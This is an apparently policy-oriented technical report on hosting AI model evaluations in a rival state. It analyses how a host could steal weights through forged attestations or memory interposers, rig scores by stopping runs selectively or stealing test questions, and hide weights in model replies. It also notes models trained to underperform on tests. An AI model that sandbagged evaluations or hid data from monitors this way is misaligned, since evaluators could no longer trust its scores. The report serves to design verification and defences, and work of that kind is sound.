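Since the makers can't repair existing processors, researchers have proposed that users accept only machines that a trusted organisation vouches for. Every processor has a unique identifier, which appears in the attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate. In Sakurai's scheme, TEE Anchor, an organisation such as a cloud company signs a certificate for the identifier of each machine it guards. The user checks the attestation report as usual, then looks for a certificate with the same identifier. On Intel machines the extra check took about five milliseconds.

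The scheme also covers stolen keys. The manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to one processor, so a report forged with a stolen key carries the identifier of the processor the key came from. If that processor is in a server outside the cloud company, the identifier won't match any of the company's machines.

Intel has proposed a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) link the attestation report to a second security chip in the server, whose certificate comes from the cloud company. A separate group with a similar name, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a register of processors and their locations. Its members inspect machines in person and vote on new entries.

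All of these schemes establish whose building a machine is in, which helps when the building's owner has no interest in attacking the machine. Rezabek and colleagues assume this, calling the data centre a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" that would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from an attack. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the trusted organisation's own machines.

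A cloud company in State B may accurately certify that the evaluation machine is in its data centre, behind guards and cameras. But the cloud company answers to State B's government, and its guards will let engineers in if the government orders it. The company in State A already knew that the machine was in State B, so it learns almost nothing from the certificate about the danger it faces.

The engineer at Ritual makes the same argument about blockchains, and advises users to treat an enclave as compromised if the machine and all its connections are within reach of a government that can secretly compel the operator. The engineer's example is the American national security letter, which demands records and forbids the recipient to disclose the demand. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. These letters cover only certain kinds of records, so they are a better example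 of secrecy than of access to hardware. Still, a company has less reason to worry about its reputation when it acts on a secret order from its government.

A list of approved processors would make State B's work somewhat harder. If the company in State A accepted only one processor, a key from another machine would be useless, and State B would have to attack the evaluation machine itself. State A could also choose the machine and record its identifier before shipping it. But State B's engineers would still have unsupervised access to the machine, and the TEE.fail attack took about 15 minutes. The Proof of Cloud Alliance plans to monitor registered machines continuously but has not yet started. If State A's inspectors monitored the machine on site, the two states would in effect share custody of it, much as in the small, jointly secured clusters that Baker and colleagues describe.

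## Stealing the weights

A host state has stolen a model when it can run a copy on its own machines without the owner's permission, and the copy works about as well as the original. State B would need all or nearly all of the weights, in decrypted form. It would also need to know the architecture (how many layers the model has, how large they are and how they connect), though *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that a thief might infer this from the weights. Beyond that, the thief needs only computing power, which RAND estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

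### What falls short of theft

An encrypted copy of the weights does not count as stolen weights, because State B can't use it without the key. State B can get such a copy easily, since the weights arrive over its cables and may sit on its disks. Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic warn in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) that a thief might store encrypted weights and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption. A model's lead lasts only months, so State B would gain little if the encryption were broken ten years later. But a key that leaked a week after State B copied the weights would be as useful as one stolen the same day.

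A fragment doesn't count either, because a model's layers work in sequence, each taking in the output of the one before, and a copy with half its layers missing produces nonsense. State B might be able to train replacements for a few missing layers, but the more it has to replace, the closer it comes to training its own model. It can do without some precision, though. Developers often round weights to save memory, and storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the file and usually reduces the model's ability only a little, so half the data may be enough if it covers the whole model. Rounding much further makes the model far worse. If the company rounds the weights before sending them, State B can't get a more precise copy than that.

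State B could also learn the architecture without getting the weights. RAND notes that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and that many more people at a company need to know it. The architecture would help State B's developers design their next model, but they would still have to train it. The same applies to training methods and other know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes these as spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. Most of that never reaches an evaluation machine.

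Distillation is different from stealing the weights, and an evaluation is a poor opportunity for it. An evaluator who sees the model's replies could train on them, but even a large test might produce only ten million tokens, while US agencies accuse Chinese firms of having collected billions of tokens.

### How State B would do it

State B's machine has to receive the weights and decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that running a model means multiplying by the actual values of the weights, and that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical for large models. So during the test, the decrypted weights are inside State B's building, and only the chip's protections keep State B from reading them.

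In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the weights are encrypted in transit and on disk, and a separate server holds the decryption key. The server checks the enclave's attestation report, encrypts the decryption key with the public key in the report, and sends it back.

State B could wait for this exchange to finish and then attack the genuine enclave, using an interposer to recover the key from memory traffic, much as researchers have recovered other keys. Or it could deceive the key server. Suppose the company accepts any genuine processor of the right type, and State B has already extracted an attestation key from one of them:

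1. State B starts an ordinary program outside any enclave and gives it a public key of State B's choosing.
2. The program sends the company a forged report with the measurements the company expects to see.
3. The company's server finds a valid signature and the right measurements, and sends the key.
4. The program decrypts the weights and saves a copy.
5. The program runs the agreed test on the real model and returns the true score, with a signature that looks genuine.

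If the host state steals the weights, the evaluator still gets a correct result, so neither side has a reason to question it. Someone might still notice the theft in another way.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a simpler method that doesn't require attacking the hardware. If the company fixes a flaw in its enclave program but the key server still accepts the old version, State B can run that version and exploit the flaw. The attestation report would still be accurate. The company has to withdraw approval from each faulty version, and from any enclave running in debug mode, which lets the host look inside.

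A single theft would end the weights' confidentiality, because State A can't take a copy back. If State B had a 1 per cent chance of success in each evaluation, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one theft over 50 evaluations. The chances probably wouldn't be independent, since a method that worked once would tend to work again until the company changed its hardware.

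### How much data has to leave

The sizes below are illustrative. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, so the example assumes a trillion weights of one byte each.

| What leaves the enclave | Size | Use to State B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1 terabyte | It can run the model |
| The key to the encrypted weights | 32 bytes | The same, if it kept the encrypted file |
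| All the replies in a test of ten million tokens | At most 21 megabytes | 0.002% of the model |
| A score out of 1,000 | About 10 bits | None |

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. But State B doesn't need a fast connection, because it owns the data centre and its staff can carry a disk out.

The figure for the replies assumes the worst case, in which every token carries stolen data. A model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has about 131,000 entries, each token carries at most 17 bits, so ten million tokens carry 170 million bits, or about 21 megabytes. State B would need roughly 47,000 such tests to receive the whole model.

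An agreement can therefore stop weights from leaking through the results by capping the results' size. The cap would do nothing against a host that has broken the hardware, because that host doesn't use the results to get the data out. It also wouldn't protect the key, which would fit into 16 tokens. A malicious program inside the enclave could hide the key in a single sentence, so the company still has to inspect the code.

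### Weights hidden in a model's replies

By contrast, a company that serves millions of users sends out so much text that an attacker who controls its servers could hide the weights in the replies, for example by choosing between synonyms according to the next bit of stolen data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimate that with about a terabyte of traffic a day, an attacker could steal a 1-terabyte model in about a day.

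Their defence relies on a model's replies being almost reproducible. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one using a random number derived from a seed. Anyone who runs the same model on the same question with the same seed should get the same reply. In practice the calculations differ slightly between runs, because processors round their results and the order of the additions depends on how busy the machine is. Rinberg and colleagues found that, because of these differences, more than one next token was possible at only about 2 per cent of positions.

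In this system, the company logs every question, reply and seed. A separate server that the attacker doesn't control reruns a random sample and calculates how likely each token would be in an honest run. It can check a whole reply in one pass, which takes much less computation than generating the reply token by token. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can hide data only at the few positions where honest runs also differ.

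Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters on 500 questions from real conversations. With the largest model, they could limit a hidden leak to less than 0.5 per cent of what the replies could otherwise carry, while wrongly flagging less than 1 per cent of honest tokens. The theft that took a day would now take more than 200 days. That delay would use up most of a typical model's lead.

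These numbers are an upper limit on what any attacker could achieve, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be smaller. But they estimated the limit from ordinary questions, and they say it remains unknown whether an attacker could find questions that leave many more positions open. They also didn't test models anywhere near a trillion parameters.

The method also depends on conditions that a rival's data centre doesn't meet. The checking server must be trustworthy and the logs complete. The attacker must not be able to predict which replies the server will check, or to influence the random numbers. Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody leaks data through side channels, such as the timing of replies, and they explicitly exclude attackers with unrestricted physical access to the hardware, which State B would have.

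State A could instead run the checking server at home, where it has its own copy of the model. But the server has to see the questions to rerun them, and in a double-blind test the company isn't allowed to see them. The server would therefore need its own enclave, this one trusted by State B. For a single evaluation this is hardly worth the trouble, because a cap on the size of the results is enough to protect the weights.

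### What an enclave adds to weight security

RAND's five security levels describe the attackers that a system can probably withstand:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts.
- SL3: criminal groups and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4: most of the standard operations of leading state-backed hackers.
- SL5: most of the operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority.

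Confidential computing, the industry's name for running programs in enclaves, first appears at SL4. Most security measures protect weights in storage or on the network. An enclave also protects them while the model is running, even if an attacker controls the machine's operating system. The more than 30 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much of what SL4 and SL5 require, but they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024 RAND still considered it not ready for production use, and thought nobody could reach SL5.

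RAND's recommendation, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, requires that the enclave be protected against physical attacks, that the key to the weights be generated and stored inside it, and that its code be fixed in advance, audited and signed. The products an evaluation would use today arguably fail the first condition, since Intel and AMD say their memory encryption doesn't cover the physical attacks published since 2024. If so, a model in State B's data centre would fall short of SL4 even if everyone followed the instructions perfectly. A government that wanted a rival's best model might well make stealing it a top priority, and the relevant standard would then be SL5.

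Most of RAND's other measures can't make up for this, because they depend on who controls the building. At SL3, staff regularly sweep the premises for unauthorised devices. SL4 bans devices near the machines that store the weights, and SL5 requires supervision for everyone who goes in. These rules would make it hard to install an interposer in the company's own data centre, but in State B the people doing the sweeps would work for State B or under its laws.

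The documents on confidential computing can be more reassuring. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a later security guide, repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that looks after digital assets, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Vaultody has an interest in saying so, and the published attacks contradict it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic are more careful. They list physical attacks and forged attestations among the risks, and cite an industry definition that only requires an enclave to ensure that an attack is not "economically or logically viable". That may be enough against a cloud company, but not against a rival state.

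AI companies themselves may be well short of SL4. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. Companies don't disclose their security levels, but if the guess is right, the developer's own network may still be the easier target.

### Keeping the weights from the host

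The surest defence is to keep the weights in State A and have the company run the evaluation there, using encrypted questions sent by State B. State B's engineers then have no machine to attack, although its hackers can still attack the company's network. But State A now controls the hardware, so State B has to worry that State A could learn its questions or fake a pass. Moving the machine to a third country reduces both worries only as far as both sides trust that country.

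If the AI company does have to send the weights abroad, it can release the decryption key late and for a short time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline and connecting it only when the enclave needs the key. They note that a cloud company's own key service is the most convenient option, but that the cloud company could then get at the key. RAND's condition would put the key inside the enclave from the start, which protects it from the AI company's own staff and from hackers in its network. But against a hostile host, the AI company would do better to keep the key in State A until the last moment and approve each release by hand.

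Releasing the decryption key late prevents State B from decrypting a copy it made in transit, and lets the company cancel the test if something looks wrong. It doesn't help once the test has started. A long evaluation might run for hours, far longer than the TEE.fail attack took. A host with a forged report ready could wait for the key to arrive.

Splitting the model between two sites would keep a complete copy out of State B. For example, the company could run the first and last layers in State A and send the intermediate results to State B's machine for the layers in between. State B would then have to steal the missing layers from State A or train replacements using the intermediate results it had seen. Getting the missing layers would be easier if there were only a few. But if the company kept back most of the layers, State B would host only a small part of the test and have to trust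 State A for the rest. Splitting would also slow the test, because each new token requires a round trip between the sites. If each trip took a fifth of a second, a 1,000-token reply would take over three minutes longer. Running many questions at once would make this delay tolerable.

The company could also send a weaker model. A smaller or older version would be worth less to a thief, particularly if open-weight models had already caught up with it. But a test before release is usually meant to find out what the strongest version can do, and a weaker model's failure to help with a cyberattack is little evidence that the strongest version would fail too. This defence suits trial runs, where the two states want to practise the procedure, and tests of models that are close to publication anyway.

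The company could also mark the weights by making tiny changes to the copy it sends, so that it could recognise that copy later. A mark doesn't prevent theft, and it deters only a thief who expects the company to examine the stolen model. State B could run the model in secret, or retrain it in the hope of removing the mark. If it obtained two copies with different marks, it could compare them to find the changes.

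Finally, the company could seal the server in an enclosure that wipes the machine's keys when sensors detect opening, drilling or unusual temperatures. This defence is aimed at the published interposer attacks, which require an engineer to open the machine. Security modules that banks use to store keys already work like this, but they are small and hold little data. A server full of GPUs is harder to enclose because it needs a lot of power and cooling, and cables have to get in and out. Baker and colleagues list the design and manufacture of suitable enclosures among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

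Even a good enclosure protects only the machine inside it, so the company's key server would have to accept reports only from that machine's processor. The two states would also have to agree on who builds the enclosure. State B might suspect that a sealed box from State A contained spying equipment, and would want to open one before letting it into a data centre. If State A sent a spare for inspection, State B's engineers could use it to practise breaking into the enclosure.

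## Falsifying the result

A host state can steal a model's weights without changing its test score. It falsifies a result if it changes the score, or hides part of the evaluation, so that the evaluator reaches a different verdict than it otherwise would have.

### Wrong but not falsified

A result can be wrong without any tampering. The questions may miss the danger the evaluators meant to measure. A model also picks its words partly at random, so a borderline model might pass one day and fail the next. People also make mistakes. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an evaluation has four stages (identity, execution, scoring and claim review), and a failure at any of them can change the reported score even though the model is the same. For example, someone might load last month's version or use a marking program that misreads correct answers.

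The model may also do worse on a test than it could. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that evaluators may lack the resources or techniques to bring out its full ability, and that the developer or the model itself may hold back on purpose. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing AI chips in tamper-proof cases with a second processor that checks what the chips do. They consider it a very difficult open problem, even with such hardware, to make tests work on models trained to underperform.

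An enclave would run such a model correctly and sign its low score. If State B's company trained the model that way, it cheated, but it could have done so without controlling the machine, wherever the test took place.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for safety filters in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. Their system uses an enclave to prove that a filter checked an AI agent's replies. One filter they tried caught only 54 per cent of unsafe messages, so they warn against treating proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

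### Four places to interfere

State B can interfere when the model and tests go into the enclave, while the machine computes, when the chip signs the report, and when someone decides which runs count.

Attestation measures the software in the enclave, but the weights and questions are loaded later, as data. If the program doesn't record which weights it received, State B could falsify the result without attacking the chip by feeding a different model to the approved program, and the attestation report would still be accurate. This is easiest when State B hosts a model from one of its own companies, because the company supplies the weights and State A has never seen them. It is much harder with State A's model, since the company in State A encrypts the weights for the enclave and can have the program check their hash on arrival.

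**Computing.** During the test, the program keeps a count of failed questions in memory. A host that can write old encrypted data back, as in the BadRAM attack, could restore the earlier value each time the count rose. This also breaks integrity. State B would have to know where the program keeps the count, act at the right moment, and find a way to alter memory on a current server.

The evaluator could catch a false count by marking the replies again, if the enclave sends them out with the score. An agreement that lets only the score leave, to protect the weights, would rule out this check. But the replies to one test can carry only a tiny fraction of a large model's weights, so the agreement can let them out with little risk of theft.

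**Signing.** With a forged attestation, State B could skip the test and report any score it liked. Forgery is hard only as long as the chip protects its key and its measurements. Jin and colleagues tested cruder tampering. They changed the program 10 times, a byte of the signed report 100 times and the agent's response 100 times, and verification detected every change. However, they assumed that Amazon, whose cloud they used, keeps the signing key safe. A host with the key could sign a new report.

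*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents an enclave protocol for AI safety tests and suggests running the same test on enclaves from several makers. A forger would then have to break the enclave design of every maker the evaluator requires. But every enclave would hold the weights and questions, so breaking just one would leak them.

State B can also leave the program alone and pick among genuine results. It starts the test, stops any run that is going badly, and lets only a favourable one finish. Each attestation report is accurate, but the evaluator doesn't know about the stopped runs, so the evaluation as a whole lacks integrity. State B needs only control of the power switch to do this.

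If only the evaluator can decrypt the score, State B can't tell a good run from a bad one, so it doesn't know when to stop. But if the program writes "pass" or "fail" to memory after each question, State B might be able to tell by using an interposer to recognise the encrypted words. A device that can only read memory could therefore help to falsify a result.

### False passes and false fails

Making a good model look bad is usually easier than making a bad model look good. Suppose State B hosts State A's model and wants it to fail. If State B can overwrite some of the encrypted weights with random bytes, those weights will decrypt to noise, and enough noise will make the model answer badly. State B doesn't need to know what any of the weights mean. It would probably have to overwrite them while they pass through the main processor's memory, since none of the published attacks reached the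 GPU's memory. It would also have to limit the damage, because a model that produced only gibberish would look broken.

To fake a pass, State B could forge the report or substitute a model that behaves better. If the evaluator sees the replies, State B needs good answers that are convincing over hundreds of questions. A substitute model can produce them, particularly if State A has never seen the real one.

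A low score is sometimes the good result. Petrie and colleagues mention tests that show a model does not exceed some level of capability, and others that show it exceeds some level of safety. A damaged model will do badly at designing a weapon, and so pass a test meant to show that it lacks that ability.

| What State B does | Test of ability to do harm (low score passes) | Test of safe behaviour (high score passes) |
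|---|---|---|
| Damages the model or substitutes a weaker one | False pass | Usually a false fail |
| Supplies better answers than the model's own | False fail | False pass |

Many safety tests only look for harmful content. A marking program might count a damaged model's nonsense as harmless, and the model would then pass both kinds of test.

Tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping people obtain weapons of mass destruction, are the most likely to decide whether a company may deploy a model. A pass on these tests is easy to fake, and a state would want to fake one when it hosts the tests of its own company's model. It can do so without damaging anything, because the company can hand over an older, weaker version. Making State A's model fail is much harder, because State B would need to forge the report or supply expert answers that the model couldn't give.

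### Stolen test questions

State B can also get a false pass by stealing the questions. Suppose State A supplies secret questions for a test of State B's model, and State B extracts the key that decrypts them. State B's company can then train the model to give safe answers to those questions or, on a test of dangerous abilities, useless ones. The model passes the next test, and the program, weights, attestation report and replies are all genuine. Schnabl and colleagues want the test data kept secret to prevent such cheating.

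The questions are much smaller than the weights. A test of 500 questions with 100 tokens each contains 50,000 tokens, or a few hundred kilobytes of text. The theft also does its damage later. If State A doesn't notice it, State A will keep trusting scores from a test that no longer measures anything and will use the same questions on new models.

State B could combine this with selective stopping. It could stop the first run after reading the questions, retrain the model for a week, and start again. To prevent this, State A can require the company to commit to a set of weights before the questions arrive, and accept no others.

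### How much selective stopping gains

Suppose, for illustration, that State B hosts a model from one of its own companies, and the model falls slightly short of the standard, so that an honest run passes with a probability of 0.2. State B can make ten attempts without State A seeing the failures. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so the chance of at least one pass is about 89 per cent. With three attempts the chance would be about 49 per cent, and with twenty it would be about 99 per cent.

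The method works only for models near the pass mark. If a model must refuse 950 of 1,000 dangerous requests, one with a 94.3 per cent chance of refusing each request will pass about one run in five. One with a 90 per cent chance will pass less than one run in a million, and ten attempts still leave its chance of passing below one in 100,000. Shorter tests are easier to pass this way. With 100 requests and a pass mark of 95, the 90 per cent model passes about 6 per cent of runs, and ten attempts raise its chance to about 45 per cent. These figures assume that all requests are equally difficult. If the model always refuses some requests and never refuses others, its score varies less and State B gains less from repeating the test.

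Researchers can cheat in the same way by running an experiment many times and publishing the best result. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) presents K-Veritas, a tool that reports every run, including failed and interrupted ones, to an independent service. The service holds the signing key, and the final record includes the number of runs. Researchers can still hide runs they make without the tool.

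State B would find it harder to hide a run in an enclave evaluation, because the program needs the questions. If State A keeps the key to them, the program has to request it each time it starts, and State A can count the requests. State B could get around the count by extracting the key during the first run, or possibly by saving the enclave's encrypted memory early in a run and restoring it later. Schnabl and colleagues include such rollbacks among the attacks they consider, but their published protocols omit protection against replays.

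The two states also need a rule for runs that don't finish. If these runs don't count, State B can stop its own model's bad runs without penalty. If they count as failures, State B can fail State A's model by switching off the power. A sensible rule would depend on who made the model. If the host's own company made it, an interrupted run should count against the model, since the host can keep the power on. If a rival made it, the evaluator should repeat the run with new questions.

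Fixing the random seed in advance reduces what State B can choose from, but rounding differences still occasionally change a token, and one different token can change the rest of a reply.

### Which model was tested

In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave hashes the weights, the test program and the questions, and signs the hashes together with the score. The result goes into a public log. When a user later talks to the model, another enclave hashes the weights it has loaded and stops if they don't match the tested ones. This prevents a company from passing the test with one model and serving another, provided that its users demand the second enclave's report and State B can't forge it. The check need not slow down every reply, because an enclave can hash the weights once at startup and refer back to that hash afterwards, as in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic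 Computations* (2026).

The hash changes completely if a single weight changes. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify models between the outside tests and the release, and after any such change the hash would no longer link the model to its score. The states could repeat the test each time. They could also accept small changes, and Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping secure records of a model's versions to show how much the released one differs from the tested one. Deciding what counts as small would be difficult, since a little retraining might stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

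The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues had a similar problem. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so they tested a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with its weights rounded to four bits. Their protocol can certify that one model is a rounded copy of another, but that doesn't show that the two behave alike. The rounded copy scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, and the full model 58.9 per cent. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to the rounding and to how much text each version could take in at once.

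Scher and Thiergart warn that even in a data centre both states trust, it may be difficult to ensure that the correct model is being evaluated. The company supplies the weights, and inspectors watching the machine can't tell from anything in the building which weights the company uses elsewhere. To find out, the states would have to check the places where the model runs after the test, or where the company trained it. For example, a verifier could repeat part of the training and compare the hash of the resulting weights with that of the tested model.

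In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that matching hashes across training, testing and deployment was one to four years away, and doubted that existing chips were secure enough for use between states. They suggested that intelligence agencies look for signs that a state is using far more capable models than it has submitted. The economic effects of such models might be visible, but their use in hacking or AI research would be harder to detect.

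### Fixing the test in advance

The company and the evaluator can each cheat if they see the other's material first. The company could train on the questions, and the evaluator could choose questions that it knew the model would fail. To prevent both, the company first publishes a hash of its weights, and the evaluator publishes a hash of a large pool of questions. Neither can then change its material unnoticed. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses the same method to fix private inputs before a computation starts. The evaluator's hash must cover a long random number as well as the questions, or an opponent could guess short questions and check the guesses against the hash.

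The two sides can then draw questions from the pool at random. Each picks a secret number and publishes its hash, then both reveal their numbers. The sum determines the questions and the model's random seed. Neither side can control the sum, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. The side that reveals last could still refuse if it disliked the outcome, so the agreement should penalise a refusal as it would an interrupted run.

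A random draw also makes stolen questions less useful. If the pool contains 10,000 questions, each test uses 500 and the rest stay outside the enclave, one theft gives State B 5 per cent of the pool. On average, State B would already have 25 of the 500 questions in the next test. After thefts from ten tests, it would have about 40 per cent of the pool, so the evaluator would have to keep adding new questions.

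The company in State A can protect itself against a false fail by planting questions with known answers. Before sending the weights, it runs a set of questions at home and records the replies. The program mixes these questions with the evaluator's, so State B can't tell which are which. If State B spoils 5 per cent of all replies, 100 planted questions have about a 99 per cent chance of revealing it.

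Planted questions help less with State B's own model, because State A doesn't know how the real model would reply. The evaluator could still include general questions that any model of the declared ability should get right. These would expose a badly damaged model or a much weaker substitute, but not a model that underperforms only on dangerous subjects. A host that can read the questions inside the enclave could also pick out the planted ones and answer them correctly.

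### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

Most of these safeguards depend on the enclave's signature, so a host that can forge it can also fake the hashes and the planted answers. A zero-knowledge proof removes this dependence. It is a file that lets a reader check that a computation gave a certain output, without revealing the computation's private inputs.

To prove that it ran a model correctly, the party that holds the weights first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to those weights. It then runs the model and expresses the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers. Checking each equation would mean redoing the calculation, so the verifier poses random challenges that only someone with a correct solution can answer, except by extreme luck. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how this works for long sums, which make up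 most of a language model's arithmetic. Each round of challenge and answer halves the problem, so checking a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to evaluations. The method proves each reply separately and can combine the proofs so that the reader sees only the final score. The reader can verify that a model with a given fingerprint got that score on a given set of questions without trusting the chip, its maker or the machine's owner. A user can later challenge the company to prove that a particular reply came from the same model. If one reply in 100 came from a different model, 300 random challenges would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing the substitution.

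South and colleagues worked with small models, such as classifiers of handwritten digits and a miniature language model. The computation needed for proofs has since fallen a great deal. zkLLM, a 2024 system, needs 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights, according to Xia and colleagues. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that has handled a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. All three ran on a single GPU.

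| System | Weights in the model | Proving time per token of text | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 0.02 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.01 seconds | Yes |

The systems prove different things, so the times are only roughly comparable. By default, FlashProve checks a single new token after each 1,024 tokens of text, although it can check a whole reply against a looser standard. It doesn't check the random choice of words, and it accepts a reply that has been cut short. Sable covers every token of the reply, where the reply ends, and the seed. If the evaluator sets the seed, repeated runs give identical replies, so the host gains nothing by stopping runs selectively.

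In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) described proofs for models with tens of billions of weights as computationally prohibitive. Sable and FlashProve have since made that judgement out of date. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) said the method still needed research at the scale of the leading models. This remains fair, because nobody has published a proof for a model with trillions of weights.

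The computing cost would probably be bearable for a single evaluation. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving a ten-million-token test on the 32-billion-weight model would cost about $156 and take one GPU 2.6 days. If cost and time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving the same test on a trillion-weight model would cost about $5,000 and take one GPU about 82 days, though many GPUs could share the work.

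Some methods need less computation because they check only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a random sample of a model's layers, and its experiments include one on a 70-billion-weight model. If State B altered one layer out of 80 and the verifier checked eight, State B would escape detection nine times out of ten. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM, by revealing the values along one path through the network. Its guarantee is weaker, and each check reveals some of the weights.

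Full proofs also have drawbacks. Sable rewrites the model in whole-number arithmetic so that every step has exactly one right answer. For the 32-billion-weight model, the rewritten version's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3 per cent of positions. Two other rewritten models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests. The company would have to deploy the rewritten version or accept that the score belongs to a slightly different model. Solberg also estimates that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. The ten-million-token test would require about 2,400 proofs.

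Proofs also don't hide the evaluator's questions from whoever makes them, because the prover has to run the model on those questions. If the company made the proof at home, its weights would never leave State A, but it would see the questions. It couldn't train the tested model on them, because it would already have committed to that model's weights. But it could train its next model on them, so the evaluator would need new questions each time.

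Another option is to make the proof inside an enclave in State B. The enclave would protect the weights and the questions. If State B broke in, it could steal both, but it still couldn't produce a valid proof of a false score for the committed model and questions. *Beyond Training* cites research by Chan and colleagues that combines proofs with enclaves to spread the computation. With Sable, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so a one-hour test would keep the same machine busy for about two days.

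## Who would find out, and who could prove it

State A might suspect State B of cheating but be unable to convince anyone else, or it might find proof only after the damage was done. It needs to detect and prove the cheating before State B has a full copy of the weights or, if State B falsified a test result, before anyone acts on the score.

### What a theft leaves behind

Stealing a model's weights does not change its test results, so evidence of the theft would have to come from the machine, from a copy that turns up elsewhere, or from people who know about it.

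State A could put seals on the machine and film it. Scher and Thiergart expected such measures to be feasible within one to five years, but noted that they only help to detect violations, so some form of enforcement is also necessary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text, cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which increasingly supplements its inspections of nuclear sites with round-the-clock surveillance.

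Seals work best against a state that has to tamper with many machines. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an enclosure for verifying AI agreements only needs to show signs of tampering, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unseen. Suppose State B could open a sealed machine without leaving a trace one time in three. State A would almost certainly find out if State B had to open 20 machines, but stealing a model's weights requires opening only one, so State B would have a one in three chance of leaving no trace.

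State B might not have to open the sealed machine, because it could obtain the weights with a report forged on another machine. If it did open the sealed one, the broken seal would prove only that somebody had opened the case, and State B could say that a technician had replaced a fan.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that seals will give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever. The design therefore relies on cameras, sensors or guards of varied backgrounds to watch the hardware continuously. An attacker can still rehearse in secret on a replica.

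Live surveillance could also stop the theft if the company saw somebody open the case before it had released the decryption key, because it could then withhold the key. Once the company had released the key, State B would need only minutes to copy the weights. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can intervene, leaks that take days or weeks, which a response team can interrupt, and leaks so slow that the model is out of date before the thief has all of it. A host that copies the decrypted weights straight to a disk would probably fall into the first group.

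### Recognising a copy

The company might also come across a copy of its model in use. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that miqu-1-70b, which an anonymous user published in 2024, was an internal model that a company had shared privately for early access. Also in 2024, outsiders who questioned Llama3-V showed that it derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without credit, and its makers withdrew it.

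Developers can make a stolen copy easier to recognize with a fingerprint, a feature that identifies the model. They can train the model to give an odd reply to a secret question, or use a feature it already has, such as a pattern in the weights. The fingerprint has to survive changes to the model, because a thief would probably train the copy further, for example to stop it refusing requests.

Planted fingerprints do not always survive further training. In *DNF* (2026), it wiped out one scheme, while another, called IF, still worked every time. In *KinGuard* (2026), two passes through the new training data made a version of IF unreliable. The fingerprint in *ForgetMark* (2026) faded as training continued. Newer schemes do better, at least in their inventors' own tests. The fingerprint in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) remained readable after further training, and after testers merged the model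 with others, removed some of its weights or rounded them.

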